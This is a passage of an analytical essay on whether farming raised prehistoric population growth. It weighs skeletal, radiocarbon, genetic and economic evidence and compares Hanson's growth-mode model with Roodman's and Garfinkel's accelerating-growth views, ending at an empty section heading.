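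Their evidence is a set of more than 700 radiocarbon dates from the British Isles. The dates come directly from crop remains and edible wild plants, because some grains in supposedly Neolithic layers had turned out to be later. If only the population had shrunk, the numbers of dated cereals and wild hazelnut shells should have fallen together. A drop in cereals relative to nuts suggests that people changed what they ate.

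Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested the claim against plant remains from Scotland, questioned whether it holds for the British Isles as a whole, and proposed other explanations for the pattern. Charred remains make crops look less important than nuts, as they do in eastern North America, but a constant bias cannot explain a decline. However, if people in the later Neolithic moved about more, or processed their grain away from the hearth, they would have left less charred grain without growing less of it.

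Rowley-Conwy describes an older view that British farmers valued livestock above cereals from the start because their fields yielded so little. On that view, the later shift towards herding would have been smaller than the word "fail" implies. A long decline in cereals across much of Britain seems plausible, but it is not established that people abandoned them everywhere.

Even if Stevens and Fuller are right, Britons did not go back to foraging. Herding supplied most of their food, so they still had an agricultural economy. Some communities in the Baltic region and Scandinavia did go back to hunting, gathering and fishing after taking up farming, according to Olalde and colleagues. In Denmark, forest also grew back around the Zealand lake between about 3550 and 3050 BC, but farmers there seem to have cleared woodland, let it recover and cleared it again.

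### Western crops without western people in Gansu

The spread of farming into north-west China contrasts with its spread into Europe. Wheat, barley, cattle, sheep and goats from Southwest Asia began to appear around 2050 BC in Gansu, a province where routes from the steppe, Tibet and the Yellow River meet. *Genomics and social practices at Mogou and other Gansu sites* (*Cell*, 2026) examined whether western people came with these crops and animals.

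A team led by Qiaomei Fu analysed 149 genomes from 11 sites dating from about 2750 to 1050 BC. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multidisciplinary Study Sheds Light on Agricultural Diffusion, Population Movement, and Funeral Practices* (2026), people at nine of the sites used western crops or livestock, but none of the 149 genomes showed genetic influence from western Eurasia or Central Asia. The people's ancestry came mainly from populations of the Yellow River basin, the south-eastern Mongolian Plateau and the Tibetan Plateau.

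*Western Crops Reached Gansu Without Western People* (2026) describes three tests. The first placed each person on a map of genetic similarity, where all of them fell among East Asians. The second estimated how much of each genome came from different ancestral populations. The third found that the Gansu groups shared no more genetic variants with early farmers from Anatolia and Iran, or with two western forager populations, than other East Asians do.

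These results rule out a large migration, but a few traders or herders could have come and left no detectable descendants. The sample is also uneven, with 95 of the 149 people coming from one cemetery, Mogou, which was in use from about 1650 to 1250 BC, at least 400 years after the first western crops arrived. Even so, a large group of early migrants should have had descendants among the people buried there.

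Western crops may have spread from one community to the next along the mountain chains of Inner Asia, or through peoples of the Mongolian steppe, though archaeologists have found little direct evidence for the steppe route. Adopting these crops was easier for farmers in northern China than taking up farming was for European foragers. The Chinese farmers had grown millet for thousands of years, so they already had fields, stores and a farming calendar, and could try wheat on a spare plot without giving anything up. Gansu therefore shows how crops can spread between farmers, but provides only indirect evidence about how foragers became farmers.

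The spread of cereals to Gansu weakens the old argument that the speed at which farming spread reveals whether people moved. Domesticated cereals were well established in parts of the Fertile Crescent by 8000 BC and reached Gansu, about 5,800 km away, some 6,000 years later. That is an average of about 1 km a year, almost the same as in Europe. Migrants carried farming through parts of Central Asia, but the crops spread over the last stretch without them.

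## Whether population growth jumped when farming began

Childe claimed that the human population began to grow quickly as soon as people took up farming, but he had almost no way to measure it. Researchers now have well-dated cemeteries, thousands of radiocarbon dates and the DNA of living people. The cemeteries seem to support his claim, the radiocarbon dates support it in some regions but not over the long run, and some DNA studies support it while others don't.

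### More young skeletons

The French anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel argued that farming set off a surge in births, which he called the Neolithic demographic transition. His evidence comes from cemeteries, where he calculates what proportion of the people who died aged five or over died before the age of twenty. He leaves out younger children because their bones are often missing.

The share of skeletons that are young depends on how many young people there were as well as how often they died. In a growing population each generation is larger than the one before, so people who die old come from smaller generations than people who die young at the same time. If the risk of dying at each age stays the same, growth at a rate *r* multiplies the ratio of deaths at age *x* to births by exp(−*rx*). Suppose that in a population of steady size, 20 of every 100 people in the count died young,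 typically at about 12, and the rest died at about 45. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply the ratio of young to adult deaths by exp(0.01 × 33), or 1.39, raising the young share to 26 in 100.

Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, plotted the share of young people among the dead in 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere. Because farming began at different times in different places, he dated each cemetery by the number of years before or after farming arrived locally. The share rose from 20 to 30 per cent over about 1,000 years. From the relationship between this share and the birth rate in recorded pre-industrial populations, he estimated that births rose from 40 to 53 per thousand people a year (a table in the same chapter has 56 instead of 53). The rise may have been quicker. Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji, in *Testing the hypothesis of a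 worldwide Neolithic demographic transition*, estimated that it took 500 to 700 years in Europe and North Africa and 600 to 800 years in North America, where they had 62 cemeteries. *When the world's population took off* puts the increase in fertility at about two births per woman.

He thinks the cause was that mothers had more energy to spare. A breastfeeding woman becomes fertile again after she has taken in more energy than she uses for several months. Farming women ate more starchy food and no longer had to carry small children from camp to camp, so their births came closer together. The Nunamiut of northern Alaska, who had been mobile hunters, settled down between 1950 and 1965. Their fertility also rose sharply within a generation, and it was higher in years when they imported more cereals.

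The birth rate cannot have been the only thing that changed, however. If deaths had stayed at 40 per thousand people a year while births rose steadily to 53, the population would have grown about 600-fold in those 1,000 years and then kept doubling every 54 years. Bocquet-Appel therefore infers that deaths rose soon after births, because villagers drank dirty water, lived without latrines, caught diseases from their animals and weaned their babies earlier. In his model, life expectancy at birth falls from about 25 years to 18, and the population grows by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, doubling every 350 to 700 years.

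He acknowledges that nobody has detected the rise in deaths directly. This matters because the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and the cemeteries provide at best one of the two. They may not provide even that. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* (Galeta and Pankowská, 2023) cites a recent argument that the share of young skeletons responds more to changes in mortality than to changes in fertility.

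Small cemeteries add to the problem. Of the 68 cemeteries that Bocquet-Appel first studied, 72 per cent had samples of fewer than 100 skeletons. Galeta and Pankowská simulated samples of 100 from a population in which 10 per cent of deaths fell between ages 5 and 19, and the share in that age range varied from 4 to 19 per cent by chance alone. Pooling many cemeteries reduces this error, but it can't correct for communities that buried their young elsewhere. *Expected palaeoanthropological and archaeological signal from a Neolithic demographic transition* (Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz, 2004) cut the 68 cemeteries to 36 because of sampling bias.

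A cruder comparison gives a smaller difference. Among nearly 20,000 skeletons from 138 cemeteries around the world, the young made up 22 per cent of mobile foragers and 25 per cent of farmers, a gap too large to be due to chance. Farmers probably had more children than foragers, but other evidence is needed to show how much faster their numbers grew.

### Counting people by their charcoal

Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and nutshell for archaeologists to date, so summed radiocarbon dates can be used to estimate population growth. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) applied this method to foragers in Wyoming and Colorado in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. They began with 7,986 dates and dropped 86 that had measurement errors of more than 300 years. Each calibrated date is a curve giving the probability of each calendar year,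 and they added the remaining 7,900 curves together.

They then corrected for the loss of older remains, which have had longer to erode. The formula they used makes the amount surviving from *t* years before present proportional to (*t* + 2,176)^−1.39, so material 6,000 years old is about 2.4 times as likely to survive as material 13,000 years old. Finally, they plotted the logarithm of the corrected total against time and fitted a straight line. A population growing at a constant rate follows such a line, and the slope is its growth rate.

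Between about 11,050 and 4050 BC the population grew by 0.041 per cent a year, or 0.053 per cent without the correction. At 0.04 per cent, a population doubles in about 1,700 years. Other researchers had found similar rates for North America as a whole, Australia and Europe. Zahid and colleagues also calculated a rate of 0.043 per cent for the world from a series of population estimates. Economists use this kind of source, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has criticised it. The compilers of the series put the error in their figures at 100 per cent.

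Zahid and colleagues compared Europeans who were farming or taking up farming with people in Wyoming and Colorado who were still foraging during the same period. They conclude that farming did not raise the long-term population growth rate, and that something common to all people, such as the global climate or human biology, probably set it.

This conflicts less with the cemetery evidence than it seems to. Zahid and colleagues calculate that with the death rates of recent foragers, women would need an average of 4.11 births for a population to grow by 0.04 per cent a year. With 4.15 births, growth would double to 0.08 per cent. When births and deaths are this close to balanced, a small change in either has a large effect on growth. Two extra births per woman, with no change in deaths, would raise growth to about 1.5 per cent a year. No population could have sustained that for long, so births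 could have risen as much as Bocquet-Appel thinks and barely changed the long-term growth rate, provided deaths caught up.

### What the dates can miss

The match with the European rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Zahid and colleagues took that rate from a study by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan and colleagues, who had fitted a single curve to dates from about 8050 to 2050 BC. Farming arrived partway through that period, so the curve averages thousands of years of foraging with thousands of years of farming and can't show whether the growth rate changed between them. Shennan's team used the curve only as a baseline, to see where the dates departed from it.

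The American growth rate is also hard to explain. Growth of 0.041 per cent a year for 7,000 years multiplies a population by almost 18. Foragers depend on what the land produces, and Wyoming and Colorado probably did not become 18 times as productive. People may have arrived only recently and still been filling the region, they may have learned to live on a wider range of foods, or the correction for lost remains may be too small. If the region was nearly empty at the start, its early growth is weak evidence of how fast established foragers usually grew. The fitted line also leaves out a period between about 4050 and 1050 BC when the region's total levelled off and then fell. North America's population as a whole kept growing during that time.

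Summed dates also track the number of occupied places better than the number of people. Shennan's team grouped the dates from each site into phases and gave each phase the same weight, so that heavily studied sites would not dominate. As a result, a village of 200 people could count for no more than a camp of 20. If people moved into larger settlements when they began farming, the method would understate how much the population grew. Archaeologists' choices of what to date can distort the total in either direction.

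Calibrating radiocarbon dates produces false peaks, because in some centuries the proportion of carbon-14 in the air changed in a way that makes many different years look alike. Zahid and colleagues checked for this by simulating 1,000 sets of dates from a smoothly growing population. Some of the sharp spikes in the real record could be artefacts, but many of the smaller ups and downs could not. The population was within a factor of 1.25 of its long-term trend about half the time, and over a century it could grow or decline at more than ten times the average rate.

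Even faster changes do not show up in the archaeological record at all. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that most living forager populations that anthropologists have measured grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, who lived largely by hunting and fishing in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, show growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year, interrupted by crashes. One crash followed raids by Russian and Swedish war parties. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, at a time when the Sámi were complaining of hunger and a shortage of game.

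Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such swings. They took a simulated forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic errors and summed the result. The swings disappeared, leaving only changes in the average population, which followed the productivity of the land. Summed dates therefore show how many people a region could support over the long run, but not how fast the population grew when conditions allowed.

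| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, 11,050 to 4050 BC (Zahid and colleagues) | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| Early farmers, after deaths had risen (Bocquet-Appel) | 0.1 to 0.2% | 350 to 700 years |
| Sámi during growth periods (Tallavaara and Jørgensen) | 1 to 3% | 23 to 70 years |

The long-run average is the right measure for a lasting jump in growth, so losing the short swings does little harm. But because the average leaves out those swings, 0.04 per cent is not the natural pace of human increase. Forager populations could grow as fast as those of early farmers, but they ran out of food sooner.

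### Booms and busts in Europe

Shennan's team looked at regions separately, dividing 7,944 dates among 12 regions of western Europe and comparing each region with 50,000 simulations of smooth growth. In ten of the 12, all but central and northern Germany, population rose above the trend when farming arrived and later fell back. In Scotland and Ireland, population fell well below the trend.

Many regions lost an estimated 30 to 60 per cent of their people at some point, a loss comparable to the Black Death. Growing at 0.04 per cent a year, a population that had halved would need 1,700 years to recover. The same sequence followed farming's arrival in central Europe around 5500 BC and in north-west Europe some 1,500 years later, so a single bad century can't explain it. The team also found no convincing link with any of seven records of past climate. They suggested that farmers had outgrown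 or exhausted their land, but had no direct evidence that this was the cause.

Other evidence supports the booms. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found that growth inferred from European cemeteries correlated significantly with the summed dates. Shennan was also on that team, but the skeletons and the dates are separate kinds of evidence with different biases. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that population rose markedly when farming arrived around 6150 BC and peaked around 5550 BC.

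Estimates of population growth during the booms differ. The theory of the Neolithic demographic transition predicts early growth of 1 to 2 per cent a year, according to *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*. In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, rates calculated from summed dates for European regions are mostly below 0.5 per cent. Even 0.5 per cent a year is twelve times the long-term rate and doubles a population in 140 years. Some of the difference must come from averaging, since a region contains empty, filling and full valleys at the same time. The second paper also connects the booms and busts with solar activity and the stability of the climate, so the absence of a climate link is no longer settled.

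The busts are more doubtful than the booms. *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, which estimates population from the remains of settlements, finds no steep fall after farming began in central Europe or southern Scandinavia. The main increase there came in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, when people adopted wheeled vehicles and better ploughing. In central Europe, this was about 2,000 years after farming began.

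*Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) makes it harder to accept that that late increase happened everywhere. It connects a break in the region's population with the regrowth of forest between 2900 and 2500 BC. Trees had already spread back over farmland in Scania, in southern Sweden, by about 3100 BC, and on the Danish island of Zealand by 3000 to 2800 BC. Earlier work dated a decline in central Europe to between 3300 and 2950 BC. Pollen evidence does not depend on what archaeologists choose to date, so the decline in human activity looks real in these places. But it came many centuries after farmers arrived and is probably a different event from the population falls that ended the first booms.

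### Population size from maternal DNA

Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the maternal line. The maternal lines of any two women, traced back far enough, meet in a shared ancestor. If each generation has *N* mothers and all are equally likely to leave daughters, the chance that two lines meet in any generation is 1/*N*, so meetings are rarer in larger populations. Geneticists count the mutations that separate many lines to estimate when they met, then look for periods in which meetings became rarer.

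In 2011 Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain reported that populations in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa expanded soon after farming began there, growing about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of foragers. They analysed the maternal lineages associated with farmers separately. Hawks explains in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* that earlier samples of mitochondrial DNA lacked the resolution to show events of the last few thousand years.

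The choice of lineages also limits what the fivefold figure can mean. Farmers largely replaced foragers in much of Europe, so the lineages they brought with them must have multiplied. The figure therefore reflects the farmers' success rather than the growth of the whole population. Estimating the latter would require subtracting the foragers' losses, but lineages that died out can't be measured in living people.

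Studies that didn't sort lineages in this way have generally found older expansions. *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2011) is one example. Asia Research News describes an analysis of more than 900 mitochondrial genomes that found growth may have begun between about 13,000 and 9000 BC in Africa, from about 11,000 BC in Europe, and between about 10,000 and 6000 BC in the Americas. These dates fit the warming at the end of the ice age better than they fit farming, especially in Europe, where farming arrived thousands of years later.

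In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) used more data and set the mutation rate from ancient DNA. They examined over 1,700 people from 20 populations and found no change in population size that matched the local start of farming. They don't doubt that farming increased the population, since the archaeological evidence for that is strong, so their method may have missed the increase. They also warn that changes in how groups mixed can look like changes in size. Maternal DNA is therefore weak evidence either way about whether growth jumped when farming began.

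### More people without more food per hour

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles tested whether farming produced more food for the same work, which seems a natural reason for populations to have grown. He compared recent foragers with farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land. He counted the work of processing grain as well as growing it, and allowed for seed and storage losses.

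The extra work greatly reduces the return. Suppose an hour in the field produces a kilogram of grain, of which 70 per cent is edible, at 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. Before losses and processing, the return is 2,380 kilocalories an hour. If a fifth of the harvest is kept for seed or spoils, the farmer has to spend 1.25 hours in the field for each kilogram that reaches the kitchen. If husking and grinding take another hour, the return falls to about 1,060 kilocalories an hour.

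Those numbers are only illustrative, but the result is close to Bowles's average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour for cultivated cereals. His average for wild food was 1,662. Farmers' return was therefore 63 per cent of foragers', and it fell to 58 per cent after allowing for the risk of losing a whole harvest and the months farmers had to wait for their food.

The forager figures vary widely and come from few societies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the known biases make farming look better than it was, because recent farmers have improved crops and metal tools, while recent foragers have been pushed off the best land. However, UC Santa Barbara reports that people today who combine farming with foraging get two or three times as much energy per hour as hunter-gatherers. Returns depend heavily on the crop, the place and the tools. Bowles's result is good evidence against assuming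 that early cereal farming was easier than foraging, but it can't establish that farming was harder everywhere.

Even so, farming fed more people from the same area, and area limited population growth. Foraging yields less food per hour as a district fills up, because people have to travel further and eat poorer foods. Early farmers with spare land could keep clearing new plots for roughly the same yield per hour. *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical density at which some farming becomes worthwhile alongside foraging. On Bowles's averages, people would reach that density when crowding had cut the hourly yield from foraging by 37 per cent. In practice, a little farming could become worthwhile sooner, since people would give up their least rewarding wild food first.

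If this is right, population growth could be a cause of farming as well as a result. Eastern North America may be an example. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the region's population. The population nearly doubled around 4950 BC and kept growing rapidly until about 3250 BC, before the earliest known plant domestication there.

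Bowles doubts that the return per hour of work can explain why people later came to depend almost completely on farming, because they would have given up the poorer wild foods first and kept gathering the most rewarding ones. He suggests that farming spread because farmers had more children and could muster more fighters. Their population could grow even if each of them worked harder for a worse diet.

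### A higher level or a faster rate

When land can support more people, the population grows quickly until it reaches the new limit. The lasting result is a denser population, and farming almost certainly had this effect eventually. Growth stays faster only if the limit keeps rising faster than before, as it might if farmers kept improving their crops and tools. The European record trends upwards through its booms and busts, but nobody has shown that the population grew at a consistently higher rate from the time farming arrived.

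Rapid growth in each region could also produce very slow growth in the world total if regions took up farming at different dates. Suppose that every region's population grew tenfold in the 500 years after it took up farming and was otherwise constant, and that regions of equal size took up farming at an even pace over 6,000 years. Each region would grow by 0.46 per cent a year during its burst, doubling every 150 years. The world's population would never grow by more than about 0.12 per cent a year, and its average growth over the whole period would be 0.035 per cent a year, close to the rate that Zahid and colleagues found.

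The world's growth rate must still have risen at some point. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the population had always grown by 0.04 per cent a year to reach a billion in AD 1800, there would have been only a few people around 50,000 years ago, when there were certainly more. Average growth before the end of the ice age was therefore slower. But neither the summed dates nor the DNA can show whether growth sped up with the first crops or with the warmer climate that came before them.

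## Farming as a sudden change in the world growth rate: Hanson's model

The regional evidence does not show whether population growth rose permanently when farming began. In Robin Hanson's model of long-run growth, it did rise permanently, by a factor of about 250. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three growth modes, called hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, the world economy doubles at a constant interval. In the May 2000 version, farming overtakes hunting in 4856 BC.

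### Two million years in 54 numbers

Hanson modelled world product, the total value of everything people produce. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to do this over such a long period; others had modelled population. He took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived them from population estimates. De Long assumed that population growth in poor societies depends linearly on income per person, so he could infer income from population growth. Because income per person hardly changed before industry, the product series for the farming era is practically a population series. Hanson measures world product as the number of people it could have supported at subsistence.

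For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on a 1960 article. Hanson replaced its figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The first comes from genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues, who said they could not reject exponential growth between 2 million BC and 10,000 BC, a much weaker claim than that growth was exponential. Genetic estimates also usually give the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can be many times smaller than the number of people alive. If 100,000 people were alive in 2 million BC, the doubling time of the hunting mode would rise from 224,000 years to about 360,000.

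With these changes Hanson had 54 data points, 52 of them from the last 12,000 years. He first fitted a plain sum of exponential curves. This needed four terms, one of which had a doubling time of 58 years and seemed to do nothing except smooth the arrival of industry. He then tried three exponentials joined by a more flexible formula, and preferred the result:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | *a* for the switch into it |
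|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | Start of the data | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

A doubling time of 909 years is growth of 0.076 per cent a year. For hunting the rate is 0.0003 per cent.

### How the formula joins two modes

The formula is one that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

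Here *x* is the size of the old mode, *y* the size of the new one and *C* the size of the whole economy. If *a* is 1, *C* is the sum of the two. If *a* is very large, *C* equals whichever mode is bigger, so the growth rate changes the moment the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* approaches zero, the change becomes infinitely slow.

Differentiating the logarithm of *C* shows why. The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has the weight

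*w* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

As the new mode grows from half the size of the old one to twice its size, its weight rises from 33 to 67 per cent if *a* = 1, from 16 to 84 per cent if *a* = 2.4, and only from 48 to 52 per cent if *a* = 0.094.

Hanson interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the modes replaced each other, since farming and hunting competed for land and labour. Two modes of equal size then combine into an economy only 1.33 times the size of either. This is reasonable if a field cleared for barley no longer yields acorns or deer. He takes a value below 1 as a sign that the modes complemented each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better ploughs.

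The industrial value of *a*, 0.094, is harder to take literally. It implies that two equal modes make an economy about 1,600 times the size of either, and no real pair of sectors behaves like that. When Hanson circulated an earlier version, the programmer Hal Finney asked in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) whether farm output could really still exceed industrial output, as a crossover date of about 2020 seemed to imply. Hanson answers that much of today's non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode. It seems simpler to treat the industrial term as a way to fit a gradual change in the growth rate.

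### How long a sharp switch lasts

The model's switch to farming takes over two thousand years, longer than the word "sharp" suggests. This is the time farming's weight takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, during which the growth rate covers the middle four-fifths of the distance between the hunting and farming rates. The ratio of farming's weight to hunting's rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Hunting is practically flat over a few thousand years, so the ratio multiplies by 2^*a* each time farming doubles. The switch therefore takes log₂(81)/*a*, or 6.34/*a*, farming doublings.

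| Switch | *a* | Time from 10 to 90 per cent | Share of the old mode's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming, if the modes simply add up | 1 | 5,800 years | 2.6% |
| Hunting to farming, as fitted | 2.4 | 2,400 years | 1.1% |
| Farming to industry, as fitted | 0.094 | 430 years | 47% |

In Hanson's model, the transition to industry is more gradual than the transition to farming when each is measured against the doubling time of the economy before it. The industrial transition takes less than a fifth as many years, but it lasts almost half of the farming economy's doubling time.

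In calendar dates, the model's farming switch runs from about 6050 to 3650 BC. Because the switch is this long, the slow domestication of wheat, barley and rice does not contradict the model. Cereals could have taken 4,000 years to stop shattering, provided that the world's growth rate then rose within a small fraction of 224,000 years. The dates are late for Southwest Asia, where non-shattering cereals were dominant by about 6300 BC, but they are reasonable for a world total that could change only once farmers were a noticeable share of humanity.

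Hanson has described the speed of the switch in different ways. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later blog post, he wrote that each transition took much less than one doubling time of the previous mode. This is true of farming in his model but overstated for industry. In another post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he wrote that his model predicts an acceleration as smooth as the rise of industry, starting around 98,000 BC and bringing the farming world near full speed by about 3000 BC.

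That second description doesn't match the paper. The switch would last 95,000 years only if *a* were about 0.06. With *a* = 2.4, farming has no detectable effect on growth until a few thousand years before 4856 BC. In the same post, Hanson welcomed evidence that a settlement in Jordan about 20,000 years old already had artefacts typical of much later sites. Of the two versions, such finds support only the slow one.

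### One speculative paragraph

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of a well-known population series that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. As far as he could tell, its figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). De Long's series, on which Hanson relied, uses the same estimates.

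Kremer's figures for the farming era, with the doubling times that they imply, include the following:

| Date | World population | Doubling time up to the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 2,100 years |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 1,000 years |
| 3000 BC | 14 million | 1,100 years |
| 2000 BC | 27 million | 1,100 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 500 years |
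| 500 BC | 100 million | 650 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 1,100 years |
| AD 1500 | 425 million | |

Hanson's farming mode is easy to recognise in the population figures. Growth is very slow until 5000 BC, and from 4000 BC to AD 1500 the population doubles every 930 years on average. Fitting almost any curve with a constant growth rate for farming would give a doubling time of about 900 years and a switch in the fifth or sixth millennium BC.

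Hanson's revisions barely affected farming. The version that Finney quoted in March 2000 had a farming doubling time of 908 years, a switch in 4904 BC and the same *a* of 2.4. The doubling time for hunters just before the switch changed more, from 130,000 years in that version to 224,000 two months later. The farming figures stayed stable only because both versions drew on the same guesses for the same period.

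The estimated sharpness of the switch depends mostly on the first two rows. With *a* = 2.4 and Hanson's other values, the economy grows by 29 per cent between 10,000 and 5000 BC. If the modes simply add up, it grows by 89 per cent. The atlas's figures give 25 per cent, which favours the sharp switch. But if 2.7 million people had been alive in 10,000 BC, instead of 4 million, simple addition would fit those two dates about as well, and the switch would take 5,800 years. An error of that size would not be surprising, since Garfinkel calls such population figures something close to armchair guesses.

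Even taking the data at face value, Hanson found that his two curves fit about equally well. They have the same number of free parameters, and the average error was 1.7 per cent for the CES curve and 1.8 per cent for the plain sum. Part of that difference comes from how the two curves model industry, so the evidence for *a* = 2.4 over *a* = 1 at the farming switch is even weaker.

Other long-run series don't provide an independent check. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison made some estimates himself but used McEvedy and Jones's to fill gaps, and relied heavily on theirs for everything before 1500.

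### Steady acceleration as the rival view

Kremer thought that growth had been speeding up all along. In his model, more people produce more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so growth rises with world population. On this view, farming and industry are parts of one accelerating curve.

The most developed version is by David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the growth of world product *y* with an equation that amounts to

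growth rate = *s* *y*^*B* + *δ* + noise.

The constant *s* reflects how much output people reinvest, *δ* accounts for depreciation, and the noise term covers plagues, bad harvests and lucky inventions. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, as it is within one of Hanson's modes, while a bigger economy grows faster if *B* is positive. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, ignoring *δ*, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 per cent.

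Without noise or *δ*, such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date, and its doubling time is always about 32 per cent of the time left until then. Roodman's median date is 2047. If the curve reached infinity then, the economy would have been doubling every 3,800 years in 10,000 BC (about 220,000 in Hanson's model), every 2,200 years in 4856 BC (about 1,800) and every 650 years in AD 1 (about 909).

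The two models disagree far more about the end of the ice age than about the farming era. The archaeological record somewhat favours Roodman's model on the end of the ice age, since the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado doubled about every 1,700 years, though these foragers may have been filling nearly empty land.

Noise is essential to Roodman's model, because a shock in one century changes the size of the economy and so its growth in every later century. Garfinkel says that when Roodman restarted the fitted model from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs. A model this random can account for slow and fast periods without separate growth modes.

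Roodman reports that most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. Only about a fifth should fall in that range, so the fit is closer than expected. The model may allow for more noise than the figures contain. If so, one likely reason is that the figures are too smooth, because people estimating ancient populations have no way to include the famines and epidemics.

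### Garfinkel's test and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel tested for steady acceleration by fitting a similar equation to population from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one date at a time. With data up to 1700, the exponent lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, and it did not become clearly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, he got a positive exponent earlier, but this result depended mainly on the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC and disappeared when he removed that interval.

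He stopped before the industrial era because a single jump in growth can be mistaken for a long acceleration. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2 per cent ever since, the same equation fitted to the whole period would still give a positive exponent.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong number. The strict form of Kremer's theory requires an exponent of 1, which Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes, but growth accelerates with any positive exponent. Garfinkel accepted this. His range includes zero and ends just below Roodman's 0.55, so the figures before 1700 are consistent with both constant growth and quite strong acceleration.

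In the same table, growth either speeds up or slows down after AD 1, depending on where the earlier period starts. From 10,000 BC to AD 1 the population doubled every 1,850 years on average, and from AD 1 to 1500 every 1,100 years, so growth sped up. But if the earlier period starts in 4000 BC, its doubling time is only 870 years.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel in the comments on the review. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would spoil the comparison by moving the later doubling time to anywhere between about 800 and 2,000 years. But he disagreed about what follows, arguing that when data are this poor, people should fall back on whichever account was more plausible beforehand, and that growth that rises continuously but noisily is simpler than three exponentials with two jumps.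 Three exponentials have many more adjustable parameters, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit the relatively good data after 1500 badly.

Christiano thinks people take the three-mode picture seriously only because of a folk belief in two revolutions, and that this belief rests on the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. He also pointed out that growth must have sped up at some point after 10,000 BC. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, from about 13,000 people in 10,000 BC.

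Garfinkel replied that simplicity should not count for so much. Foragers who move camp cannot accumulate much property, whereas farmers can build up herds, cleared fields and stores, and he found it easy to believe that this allowed faster growth. But he did not defend Hanson's clean exponentials, and thought it most likely that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

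Christiano's argument about simplicity is stronger against two jumps than against one, and he grants that farming is the better candidate for a real break. If total food is the food people find plus the food they produce, and only produced food grows steadily, growth speeds up when produced food becomes a large share of the total. This sum is Hanson's formula with *a* = 1. The mechanism that both sides can accept therefore gives the slower switch of about 5,800 years, or somewhat longer if better tools also helped people find food.

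Roodman also criticizes how Hanson and Garfinkel treat errors. To say that one curve fits better than another, a researcher has to specify what the errors should look like if the curve is right. Normally they should be independent, so that the error at one date doesn't help predict the error at the next. Hanson reports that his main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which is as long as a doubling took in the farming era. Errors that last this long suggest that the model has missed something. Hanson's comparison with steady acceleration was also uneven, because the accelerating curve he tried was a simple one with no noise in it. That curve had an average error of 10 per cent.

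### What the farming mode owes to evidence

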